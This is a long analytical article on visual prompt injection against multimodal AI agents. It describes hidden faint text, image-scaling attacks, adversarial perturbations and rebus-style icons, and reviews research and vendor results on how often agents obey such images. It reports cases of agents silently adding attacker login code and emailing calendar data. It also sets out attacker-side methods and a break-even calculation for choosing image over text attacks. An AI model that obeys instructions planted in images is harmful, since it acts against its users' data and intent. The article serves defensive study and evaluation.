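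The model received only the photograph, with no question from a user, so the printed words were its only instruction. An agent already has a task when it receives a picture, and the attacker's words must compete with that task. GPT-4-turbo was also several generations old by March 2026. The experiment shows that a model can follow instructions printed in a picture, but it is weak evidence of how often a current agent would abandon its user's request.

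Visible words also have to be large enough for the model to read. Nagaraja and colleagues took the eight instructions that had worked at least 90% of the time and printed them at five smaller sizes. The model followed them in 303 of 800 attempts (38%) at the largest of these sizes and in none at the smallest.

Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco studied legibility in more detail. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on a white background and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained any information that could help with the harmful purpose. With 6-pixel type, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 24% across the models. It rose quickly as the type grew to 10 pixels, then leveled off. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate for three of the four models, and heavy blur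 reduced Claude's rate to 0.7%.

These tests measured whether a model would answer a forbidden request, not whether an agent would drop its task, so refusals also lowered the figures. With 20-pixel type, GPT-4o gave usable help 7.7% of the time and Claude 16.4%, although both could presumably read the words.

An attacker therefore has to guess what will happen to the image before it reaches the model. If a host shrinks a picture from 3,000 pixels wide to 1,000, 24-pixel type becomes 8-pixel type, about the smallest size the models in Cisco's tests could read reliably. The same instruction might work with one host and fail with another that uses the same model.

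The Cisco team also used separate software to convert each image, and the plain text of the same request, into vectors. The attack succeeded more often when the two vectors were closer, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.99 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Blur, rotation and small type all increased the distance. An image of a sentence seems to work better when the model represents it more like the sentence itself. Attackers who use perturbations try to calculate changes to an image that produce this similarity.

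### Words too faint for people to notice

A digital image stores the color of each pixel as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. If letters on a gray wall are only slightly lighter than the wall, a person may not notice them on an ordinary screen. The pixel values still differ, and the model's image encoder can detect the difference.

Nagaraja and colleagues tested how faint the words can be. Their software printed the instruction on large, even areas of each photograph, such as sky or pavement, in a color close to the background. They compared three ways of choosing the color. The one that blended the letters most closely into the picture succeeded no more than 10% of the time, apparently because it also destroyed the outlines the model needed. The best of the three reached 64%, far below the rate for bright purple text, and fell to 18% when they faded the text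 further to match the average color of its surroundings.

Rewording the instruction while keeping its color, position and contrast the same also raised the success rate from 41% to 64%. An attacker who can send test images to the same commercial model could find such improvements without knowing its internals.

The 64% figure depends on the researchers' claim that the text is nearly invisible, but they report no experiment with human viewers. They also considered the mean squared error, which measures how much the pixels changed, but this does not establish what a person would notice. Someone scrolling past a thumbnail would probably miss the words but might find them after enlarging the photo.

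### DeepKeep's InkJect

In July 2026 DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems, announced a vulnerability it calls InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), published on the trade site IT-Online, describes the attack. An attacker places an image with concealed instructions in a public code repository. When a developer asks a model to build a feature and refers it to that repository, the model retrieves the image, reads the instructions, and writes the code the attacker wanted along with the code the developer requested.

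In DeepKeep's example, the developer wanted a basic information page for a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials that would give the attacker full access, and did not mention the addition. DeepKeep reports that the technique worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, with success rates that varied by model.

Davison's article does not give those rates or the number of attempts, so the login system might have appeared in half the trials or in one out of hundreds. Without a published method or figures, InkJect remains a vendor's claim. DeepKeep also has a commercial interest in the result, and its chief technology officer presents the finding as a reason to buy purpose-built protection. The company notified OpenAI and Anthropic, but the article includes no response from either.

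Some details of the announcement are also hard to interpret. DeepKeep mentions white text on a white background, but in a format that stores only pixels, such as PNG, a model couldn't read letters in exactly the same white as the page. The shades must have differed slightly, or the file must have stored the words in some other way. ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect*, which summarizes the press release, repeats a claim that only one earlier paper had addressed this attack. Researchers had been publishing on instructions in images for three years, so the claim could be true only of a narrow version of the attack, such as one that uses images in code repositories.

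The scenario is still plausible, and it is closer to ordinary work with coding agents than the photograph tests are. A tool fetches the image from a third party, and the developer may never open it. If the attack succeeds, the harmful code stays in the project after the conversation ends.

### Words that appear after the system shrinks the image

When a host or provider shrinks a large image, an attacker can exploit the difference between the original and the reduced version. The simplest method, nearest-neighbor reduction, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. To shrink an image by a factor of four in each direction, the software keeps one pixel from each four-by-four block, and the other fifteen have no effect on the result.

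In the toy example below, the software keeps the top-left pixel of each block. Dots represent white pixels and hash signs represent black ones.

```
Full image, 12 × 12          Reduced image, 3 × 3

# . . . # . . . # . . .      # # #
. . . . . . . . . . . .      . # .
. . . . . . . . . . . .      . # .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
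. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
```

Five of the full image's 144 pixels (3.5%) are black, so from a normal viewing distance the image looks like a white square with a few specks. All five remain in the reduced image, where they make up more than half of the pixels and form the letter T.

The same reduction keeps 750,000 of the 12 million pixels in a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph. An attacker who knew which pixels would be kept could use them for a page of text and use the other 11.25 million for a landscape.

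Most software uses a more elaborate method that blends neighboring pixels. Bicubic reduction, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 original ones. This makes the attack harder because the other pixels dilute any single change. But a fixed formula gives some of the 16 pixels more weight than others, so an attacker can work out which ones have the most influence and change those.

The attack is possible because the small image has too few samples to represent the fine detail of the large one. The same effect, called aliasing, can make a wheel in a film appear to turn backward when the camera takes too few frames per second. Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* traces the attack to 2020 research at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Attackers could use it against older computer vision systems, which often required images of one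 fixed size.

### Trail of Bits' tests of image scaling

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits applied the idea to prompt injection. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists successful attacks on six systems:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's development platform, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line program called llm
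- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an agent from another company

Trail of Bits couldn't use one image for every system it targeted. Common software libraries implement the same method of shrinking images in slightly different ways, and an image designed for one library may show only noise in another. The company therefore used a set of test images to identify each system's method before designing the attack. It does not report how many attempts this took or how often the finished images worked.

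The post's most detailed example of data theft involves Gemini CLI. The researchers had connected the agent to Zapier, a service that links online applications, through Zapier's MCP server. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but when the software shrank it, an instruction appeared in it. The model followed the instruction and used Zapier to email information from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

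Shrinking the image concealed the instruction, but the attack needed a second weakness to cause harm. The default configuration for Zapier's server set Gemini CLI to trust it, so the agent ran all of the server's tools without asking for approval. With approval switched on, the user would have seen a request to email calendar data to a stranger just after uploading a picture, and could have refused.

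Google and Trail of Bits appear to disagree about whose default was at fault. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a machine-made summary of news coverage for investors, Google did not consider this a vulnerability in its default configuration, because users must override a safety setting for the attack to work. Both accounts can be accurate, because Gemini CLI may ask for approval by default while Zapier's standard setup turns approval off. Either way, a user who follows the setup instructions is exposed.

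Even a careful user can miss the attack if the interface doesn't show the image the model receives. Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio showed the image at full resolution, where it looked harmless. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives.

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user uploaded the picture, so it did not arrive in a tool result. The same method could work on images in tool results if the host or the model's provider shrinks them. It would be harder to use with a picture posted on a web page that an agent views through screenshots, because the browser may resize the picture before the screenshot tool captures it.

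The amount of shrinking also matters. Anthropic's sample code for desktop agents shrinks the screen only slightly, and with nearest-neighbor reduction it would keep about 77% of the pixels. A message spread across that much of the picture would be hard to hide. Reduction by a factor of four discards far more pixels and makes hiding a message easier, so high-resolution photographs and scans make better carriers than ordinary screenshots.

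### How adversarial perturbations work

A perturbation does not need to contain letters. The attacker treats the image as a long list of numbers and searches for small changes that push the model toward a chosen output. In general form, the goal is:

$$\max_{\delta}\ S(x+\delta,\ t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every}\ i$$

Here *x* is the original image, *δ* is the changes made to it, and *t* is the attacker's target, such as a sentence the model should output. *S* is a score that rises as the model gets closer to the target. The condition allows each color value to change by at most *ε* (its change is *δᵢ*), so that the picture still looks much the same.

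Researchers often set *ε* to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a color value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. Changing one value this much has almost no effect on the model. But an image of only 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and the attacker can move each one in the direction that raises the score. Random noise of the same strength does much less, because its effects mostly cancel out.

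The choice of *S* depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use the probability that the model outputs the target sentence as the score, and can calculate which way to move each value. For a commercial model, the attacker must use substitutes, usually several public image encoders. The score then measures how similar the encoders' vectors for the picture are to their vectors for the target. The attacker hopes that an image that works on the public encoders will also work on the commercial model, an effect called transfer.

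For several years, attacks transferred between models better when they imitated an object than when they conveyed a sentence. An attacker could make a model describe a dog as a cat by altering the picture so that its vectors moved toward those of a cat photo. An instruction such as "search for this website" has no equivalent photo to match, and text vectors are a poor substitute because image and text encoders represent things differently.

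### How well perturbations carry a specific instruction

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, March 2026, revised August) addresses this problem by using a picture of the sentence as the target. The method also adds a faint copy of the sentence to the attacked image, so it combines faint words with perturbation. Together, the two can change each color value by at most 16.

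Ding and colleagues tested four commercial models on two tasks, with 100 images for each. In the first, the model wrote a caption, and the attacker wanted it to output a recommendation such as "Search ICML" (a machine learning conference). In the second, the model answered a science question about the image, and the attacker wanted it to answer "None of the above" whatever the question was. Another language model scored how similar each output was to the target, and the researchers counted any score above 0.3 as a success.

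| Model | Captions: success rate | Captions: average similarity | Questions: success rate | Questions: average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.34 | 82% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.25 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.35 | 79% | 0.79 |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.03 | 2% | 0.02 |

The results for questions are the stronger evidence. The average similarity nearly equals the success rate, which suggests that the model gave almost exactly the attacker's answer whenever the attack worked. The user had also asked a question, which the image had to override. Some older methods in the same comparison produced the target answer in no more than 3% of cases, so the models were unlikely to give it otherwise.

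The success rates for captions are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o's average score was 0.34 over all images, so even if every failed attempt scored zero, the successful ones would average only about 0.46. Many of the successful captions probably contained only part of the target sentence or something like it, although the researchers describe this test as requiring the exact sentence. In a larger caption test with 1,000 images, the success rates were 65% for GPT-4o, 54% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 2.5.

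Both parts of the method contributed. Removing the faint sentence cut success on GPT-4o's captions from 74% to 54%, and removing the attempt to match a picture of the sentence cut it from 74% to 22%. Ding and colleagues found that the faint sentence had little influence on its own unless someone asked the model whether the image contained text.

None of the models in these tests had tools, so a caption that contains "Search ICML" does not show that an agent would run the search, though it might influence a person who reads it. Claude 4.5's results also differed greatly from those of the other models, which makes it risky to generalize. Ding and colleagues do not establish whether Claude's developer had trained it to resist such images or whether its encoder differs more from the public ones.

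Liu and Lao got a much less alarming result. They combined two earlier methods to produce 147 altered images and asked four small open models questions about them. They compared each reply with the model's reply to the same question about the original image, which gave 6,615 pairs. The attack changed the reply noticeably in 66.4% of pairs. Only 0.76% contained anything related to the attacker's target, and two replies, or 0.03%, contained the exact phrase.

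The 66.4% figure combines very different results. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and none of its replies changed, while the other three models' replies changed almost every time. BLIP-2 shrinks images further than the other models do and compresses each one into 32 vectors. This may remove the perturbation, but Liu and Lao did not run an experiment to rule out other explanations.

Both exact matches came from a screenshot of computer code, when the user asked the model to extract all the text. The attacker's web address appeared in the transcription, where it would not seem out of place. On a scanned bill, a phrase about a card number led one model to invent an account number. The phrase most like a prompt injection, an order to ignore earlier instructions, showed no trace in any of the 945 replies where it was tested. Liu and Lao also uploaded their most successful image to GPT-4o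 by hand. The model described the image as distorted and read the original code correctly, but they tried this only once, so it is weak evidence.

Differences in method explain much of the gap between the two papers. Liu and Lao used part of AnyAttack, an earlier system, to transfer the attack from one image to another, and this step seems to erase specific words. Ding and colleagues tested AnyAttack too, and it almost never worked against commercial models. They also counted partial matches, while Liu and Lao reported exact ones separately. The low figures in *VisInject* are therefore good evidence that its method delivers instructions badly, and that an image can change a model's reply without making the model obey the instruction. They don't rule out better methods, and the other paper's results on science questions suggest that some exist.

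These changes may also be visible. Liu and Lao report a signal-to-noise figure of about 25.2 decibels for their images, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 on the scale from 0 to 255. The limit was 16, so the attack changed the whole picture by nearly the maximum allowed. The changes may go unnoticed in a busy photograph but could look like grain on a plain white document.

A manipulated image may also keep influencing an agent after the step in which it arrives. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes images that still influenced a model after more than 25 unrelated turns, because they remained in its input throughout the conversation. The model behaved normally until the user raised a topic the attacker had chosen, such as which stock to buy. It then gave the attacker's recommendation. Tool results often remain in an agent's input too, so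 an image received early in a long task might affect a decision many steps later.

### Pictures whose meaning suggests a command

An image can suggest an instruction without words or computed noise. Researchers at NVIDIA found that multimodal models would solve a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words, and act on the answer. Pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, world". A cat next to a document led to `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file, and a trash can next to a document led to a command that deleted a file.

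The attacker needs a good guess about how the model will interpret the pictures, but doesn't need access to its parameters. A person who sees a row of icons may find it odd but has no obvious reason to think it's dangerous. Software that searches the image for written words finds none.

NVIDIA presents these cases as video demonstrations and gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often a model failed to solve the puzzle or solved it without carrying out the instruction. The conditions may also have favored the attack. The model's visible reasoning included the phrase "Deciphering image puzzles", which suggests that it treated the pictures as a problem to solve. An agent that comes across the same icons while booking a flight has less reason to look for a hidden meaning. Many ordinary programs display a trash can beside a document, so a useful agent must be able to see the two together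 without deleting a file.

A rebus also can't carry much detail. Pictures can convey "delete file" but are poorly suited to conveying a particular email address, password or folder name. An attacker who wants an agent to send data to a specific place would probably have to spell out the destination, either in the image or elsewhere in the tool result. Short, common commands that need no such details are the more realistic risk, especially when the agent can run them without approval.

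## Do agents obey instructions in images more readily than instructions in text?

DeepKeep, which announced InkJect, claims that an instruction can work in an image after failing as text. Its chief technology officer said his team had placed instructions in images to manipulate models that "would explicitly flag and refuse a text-based attack," Davison reports. In contrast, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich and Leiden University report in *Render Before Reading* that models obey the same instruction less often as an image than as text. They propose turning untrusted text into images as a defense.

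The two claims don't strictly conflict. DeepKeep says that some attacks work only as images, while *Render Before Reading* measured how often the same attacks work in each form. DeepKeep published no figures, so the paper is the better guide to what usually happens. But an image can still be the better choice for an attacker, because it may not be filtered and the attacker can design it rather than just copy text into it.

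### One instruction as text, another as an image

The modality gap is the difference between how often a model obeys an instruction given as text and how often it obeys the same instruction given as an image or sound. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions. No single answer could satisfy both instructions in a pair, such as replying in French and replying in German. They gave a model one instruction as text and the other as an image, varying which instruction was the image and which came first. Each of six models answered 420 of these queries.

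When given only one instruction, the six models nearly always followed it, whether it was in text or an image. When a text instruction and an image instruction conflicted, all six followed the text more often. The ratio ranged from about 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6. The upper figure is imprecise because Kimi followed the image only about once in 420 queries, and following it once more would have halved the ratio.

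### AgentDojo results for ten models

The same team then tested agents with tools in AgentDojo, whose simulated environments include a bank, a travel service, an office workspace and Slack. They combined user tasks and attacker goals into 130 cases and tried seven attack wordings on each. A case counted as a success for the attacker if at least one wording made the agent complete the harmful action with the right details, such as a transfer to the correct account.

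In the image condition, software drew every tool output as black text on a white background. The user's request and the developer's instructions remained text. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of user tasks the agent completed while under attack.

| Model | Attacks as text | Attacks as images | User tasks, text | User tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
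| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 70.5 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.6 | 0.0 | 50.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2 | 7.7 | 71.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 60.8 | 22.3 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8 | 12.3 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 | 87.1 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1 | 41.5 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0 | 49.2 | 63.8 | 52.0 |

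No model obeyed instructions in images more often than instructions in text. But the choice of model often mattered more than the form of the attack. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite obeyed instructions in images more often than six of the other models obeyed instructions in text.

Part of the gap may come from misreading. The models sometimes miscounted the zeros in a long account number, and a transfer to the wrong account did not count as a success. When the researchers also counted attempts with wrong or missing details, GPT-5.4 mini's rates rose to 32.3% for text and 12.3% for images, and the gap narrowed slightly.

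Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the attack was in a document the user had supplied. They counted an attack as successful if the model called the attacker's chosen tool, whatever the details of the call. The success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75% to zero, but Grok 4.3 still obeyed the instructions in 64.3% of the images, down from 100%.

### Attackers who adapt to images

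The seven wordings came from a search for ones that reliably triggered unauthorized tool calls. That search probably used text, which would have biased the comparison toward text. An attacker who plans to use images would search for wordings that work in images.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran adaptive attacks, using two automated systems to optimize them separately for text and for images. They also paid seven specialists about $20,000 for 144 hours of work on the banking tasks. The specialists submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model, either as text or as images. The team then replayed the collected attacks on six models in both forms and counted a case as a success if any attack worked.

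The gap remained large for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed instructions in text in 97.6% of cases and instructions in images in 9.5%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rates were 83.3% and 31.0%. Kimi-K2.6 obeyed instructions in images in 40.0% of cases, about half its rate for text. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had almost no gap, with 100% for text and 97.8% for images.

The two strongest models had little gap between text and images either. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 14.3% for text and 11.9% for images, and GPT-5.5's was 19.0% for text and 16.7% for images. Each difference is one case out of 42, so these results don't establish that either model resists instructions in images better than those in text.

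Haiku's figures come from an unusual setting. Under its default instructions, it often asked for clarification before moving money, and no attack succeeded. The researchers added an instruction to act without asking, which made the attacks possible.

In some tests, attacks in images succeeded more often when they were optimized for images. One automated system tuned short additions to the attack text. Versions tuned for text and then turned into images succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 1.1% of AgentDojo trials, while versions tuned for images succeeded in 12.2%. A test that only copies existing text attacks into images can therefore underestimate the risk.

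### Rendering untrusted text as a defense

Zhang and colleagues call their defense Pictionary. The host converts each tool's text output to an image before giving it to the model. The model can still read the information but is less likely to act on any instructions in it. The defense requires no retraining, and the host can still run its text filter before converting the text.

The researchers compared Pictionary with three other defenses, using three new attack wordings. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 82.1% of cases. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove planted instructions, reduced the success rate to 32.1%, and Pictionary reduced it to 3.6%. The researchers did not tune the attacks to each defense, so a determined attacker might narrow the difference.

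Performance drops most when an agent has to reproduce text exactly from an image. On 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with either text or images, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% with text to 56% with images, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66% to 57%. To edit a file, the agent had to quote the code it wanted to replace, and a missing underscore was enough to make the edit fail. For Haiku, the share of edits that failed because the quoted code did not match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, although it could retry failed edits.

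On customer-service tasks, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Across both kinds of task, the images raised the cost of using the models by 26% to 55%. Misread digits could also cause harm without an attacker, for example if an agent pays a genuine bill into the wrong account.

The method also reduced obedience with synthetic speech instead of images. GPT-Audio-Mini obeyed 27.3% of the attacks delivered as text and 1.3% of those delivered as audio. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%, respectively. The provider's interface rejected one of the seven text wordings before it reached the Qwen model, so Qwen's true gap may be larger. Zhang and colleagues present the audio version as a proof of concept, not as something to deploy.

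Pictionary offers no protection when the attacker supplies the image, because a malicious screenshot or scanned page is already in the form the defense would have given it. The adaptive attackers could write any text, but the researchers' software always drew it in the same plain style. The attackers could not use perturbations, icons or misleading page layouts, so even the 144 hours of human testing did not measure what an attacker who controls the pixels can do.

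### Why models obey images less

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with written examples, while images usually appear as things to describe or answer questions about. In one comparison, the version of Qwen3.5-9B without instruction-following training obeyed 2.4% of text attacks and no image attacks, while the trained version obeyed 69.0% of text attacks and 4.8% of image attacks.

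Training of this kind cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained version of another model, InternVL3.5-38B, obeyed 50.0% of text attacks and only 2.4% of image attacks.

The researchers also trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions written in images. Afterwards, the models obeyed image attacks 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training contained no attacks. The researchers did not train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so some of the increase could come from the models becoming more obedient in general. Still, a developer who teaches a model to operate a desktop or respond to speech could weaken the protection without noticing.

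Accuracy gives some developers another reason to train models on text in images. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that light training can close the "modality gap", the loss of accuracy when a model reads a question from an image instead of as text. It is an open question whether that training would also make models more likely to obey instructions in images.

An alternative explanation is that the models can't read the instructions. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting commands in documents and asking models to copy them out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied more than 90% of the commands to add something to its answer or change the answer's format. When it answered the user's question instead, it obeyed 38% of the commands to add something and 58% of those to change the format, so it could evidently read many commands that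 it did not follow.

The same team used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text from page images and gave it to a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model obeyed 41.8% of the planted commands in the extracted text, which included OCR errors, but only 1.1% when given the page images. A host that converts images to text can therefore make an attack more effective if it passes the transcript to the model. Using the transcript only for scanning avoids this.

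The researchers also looked at where Qwen stores a planted command. When they blocked the rest of the model from using the vectors for a text command, Qwen no longer obeyed it. Blocking the image patches that showed a command barely changed the result, because the image encoder had already spread the information to other patches on the page. Blocking the whole page stopped the attack. To remove a command from an image, a defender would therefore have to change the pixels before the encoder runs.

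### Conditions that close the gap

Liu and colleagues tested six models on 191 questions about documents. The planted commands told the model to add a marker to its answer, change the answer's format, or replace the answer with a fixed sentence. For the first two commands, every model obeyed less often when the command was in an image than when it was in text.

Qwen obeyed 98.7% of replacement commands as text and 78.0% as images, a much smaller drop than for commands to add a marker, which it obeyed 73.8% of the time as text and 5.0% as images. An average over different commands could hide how often a model obeys the one an attacker would choose.

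In another version of the test, the command was on a separate page and referred to the user's question. Qwen then completed the replacement in 79.4% of text trials and 80.6% of image trials. The earlier gap between text and images had disappeared, and the remaining difference is too small to show that images worked better.

Trying several wordings also helped the attacker. With one attempt, Qwen added the attacker's text 37.4 percentage points less often when the instruction was in an image than when it was in text. After eight attempts, the gap was 3.3 points. Gemini's gap also narrowed, both for adding text and for changing the format, but GPT-5-nano's stayed large.

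Users can also close this gap unintentionally. When the researchers had the user give Gemini permission to follow instructions in the document, it obeyed every command in both forms. People often give agents this permission, for example by telling them to follow a setup guide.

None of these models had tools, so the commands affected only their answers. The experiments show that the gap depends on the command and how it is presented, but they don't measure how often an agent would send money or delete a file.

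### When an image is the attacker's better route

GPT-5.4 mini obeyed 29.2% of the fixed text attacks and 7.7% of the same attacks as images. If a system scans text but not images, the attacker has to weigh how much more often the model obeys text against the chance that the filter will block a text attack.

Let *t* be the success rate for unfiltered text, *i* the rate for unscanned images, and *d* the share of text attacks that the filter stops. The image route is better when

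$$i > t(1-d), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d > 1-\frac{i}{t}$$

For GPT-5.4 mini, text attacks succeed 29.2% of the time and image attacks 7.7%, so images become the better route for an attacker once the filter stops more than about 74% of text attacks (1 − 7.7/29.2 ≈ 0.74). If the filter stopped 81.2%, the share Meta reports for its larger Prompt Guard, 1,000 text attacks would produce about 55 successes, compared with 77 for 1,000 image attacks.

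The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to stop an attack the agent would have obeyed and one it would have ignored. The true break-even point is above 74% if the filter mostly catches crude attacks that the agent would have ignored anyway, and below 74% if it is better at catching the attacks that work.

The attacker also had seven attempts in each case and needed only one wording to work. A filter has to stop every wording that would have worked, which is harder than catching 74% of individual messages.

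The table shows the formula's results for the other models, using both the fixed wordings and the attacks collected in the adaptive tests. Each figure is the share of text attacks a filter must stop before unscanned images become the better route for an attacker.

| Model | Fixed wordings | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No successes in either form | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 90% |
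| GPT-5.5 | No image successes | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | No image successes | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 63% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 26% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 45% | 2% |

Some of these figures are based on very few successful attacks. Haiku's 50% comes from two text attacks and one image attack, and a single case accounts for the whole gap for Opus 4.7 and for GPT-5.5 in the adaptive tests. But for several models, even a mediocre text filter would make images more attractive to attackers than text.

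If an attacker puts the same instruction in both the text and an image, a host that detects it in the text might withhold the whole tool result, including the image. Pairing harmless text with a malicious image would be safer for the attacker.

The calculation also uses images that contain only plain text. A better image design that succeeds more often would lower the break-even point further. Differences in image design could also reconcile DeepKeep's claim with the academic results. GPT-5.4 mini, which appears in both, may recognize and refuse a familiar text attack but obey a carefully designed image, even though it obeys text more often on average.

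### Tests of agents that work from screenshots

An agent that sees only screenshots receives everything on the screen as an image, so an attacker can't deliver on-screen instructions to it as text. Attack success rates against these agents are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. For example, an agent might click a malicious button but never enter the password the attacker wanted, which could count as a success under one definition but not another.

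*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier benchmarks. In VPI-Bench, pop-ups, emails and chat messages contain instructions that openly state a harmful task, and language models judge whether the agent completed it. WASP uses instructions that people wrote for places such as Reddit comments. Other tests count a click on the planted content as a successful attack.

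Their own benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, divides an attack into three stages. The agent first reaches the attacker's page, then interacts with it. The attack fully succeeds only if the agent also downloads a file, types something into a fake login form or grants a permission.

The instructions in AdaptiveVPI look ordinary. The agent might see a pop-up saying that its session has expired and it must sign in again, while the button's address appears only in the page's code. A program rewrites the pop-up for up to 10 rounds, using feedback from the defense under test.

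Against agents that saw only screenshots, these attacks fully succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across 10 defense configurations. The rate was about the same, 91.99% across 11 configurations, for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The rates were high partly because the requests looked normal. A person might also click "Sign in" on such a notice, so the result is stronger evidence that agents can be deceived than that they obey commands in images.

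Other tests from 2026 show how much the definition matters:

- *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests web agents with altered images in places such as advertising slots, uses two definitions. One accepts an output close enough in meaning to the attacker's action, and the other requires exactly the right action on exactly the right button.
- *AgentHijack* (2026) follows attacks on desktop agents from the model's output to the computer. Many attacks changed the output, but a large share failed before the software executed a command. Some still had real effects on the test machines.
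- An unrelated paper on phone agents, also called *MIRAGE* (2026), found all five of its agents vulnerable. It tested one screenshot and one step at a time, so it could not tell whether an agent would have corrected its mistake. It also had no attack-free comparison to separate successful attacks from ordinary errors.

### Attack rates that developers publish

The system cards that developers publish with new models sometimes include prompt-injection tests. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

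This comparison does not isolate the effect of screenshots, because the two settings also differ in their tasks, their tools and what the attacker can change.

The number of attempts matters just as much when comparing figures. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts. The observed success rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.

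Anthropic uses another measure for its browser agent. An adaptive attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic reports the percentage of attacks that succeed, not the percentage of environments in which at least one does. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 8.0% without additional safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. Neither rate is comparable to the 78.6% for Opus 4.6, which counts repeated attempts together.

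Newer Claude models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample, a true attack success rate of about 2% could still produce this result. Attackers choose their targets, so the risk outside the test could be higher.

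A more general benchmark from the security company Gray Swan compares models from different developers. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not separate text from images, so a model with a low overall rate could still be vulnerable to one of them.

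Not every developer publishes comparable tests. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported them only for connectors, which link the model to outside services, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Evidence from real attacks

Attackers already plant instructions for agents on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. The two companies found pranks and attempts to manipulate search results, but also instructions to steal access keys, delete files and make payments. One page contained complete details for a PayPal transaction.

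Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The article does not establish how many agents obeyed.

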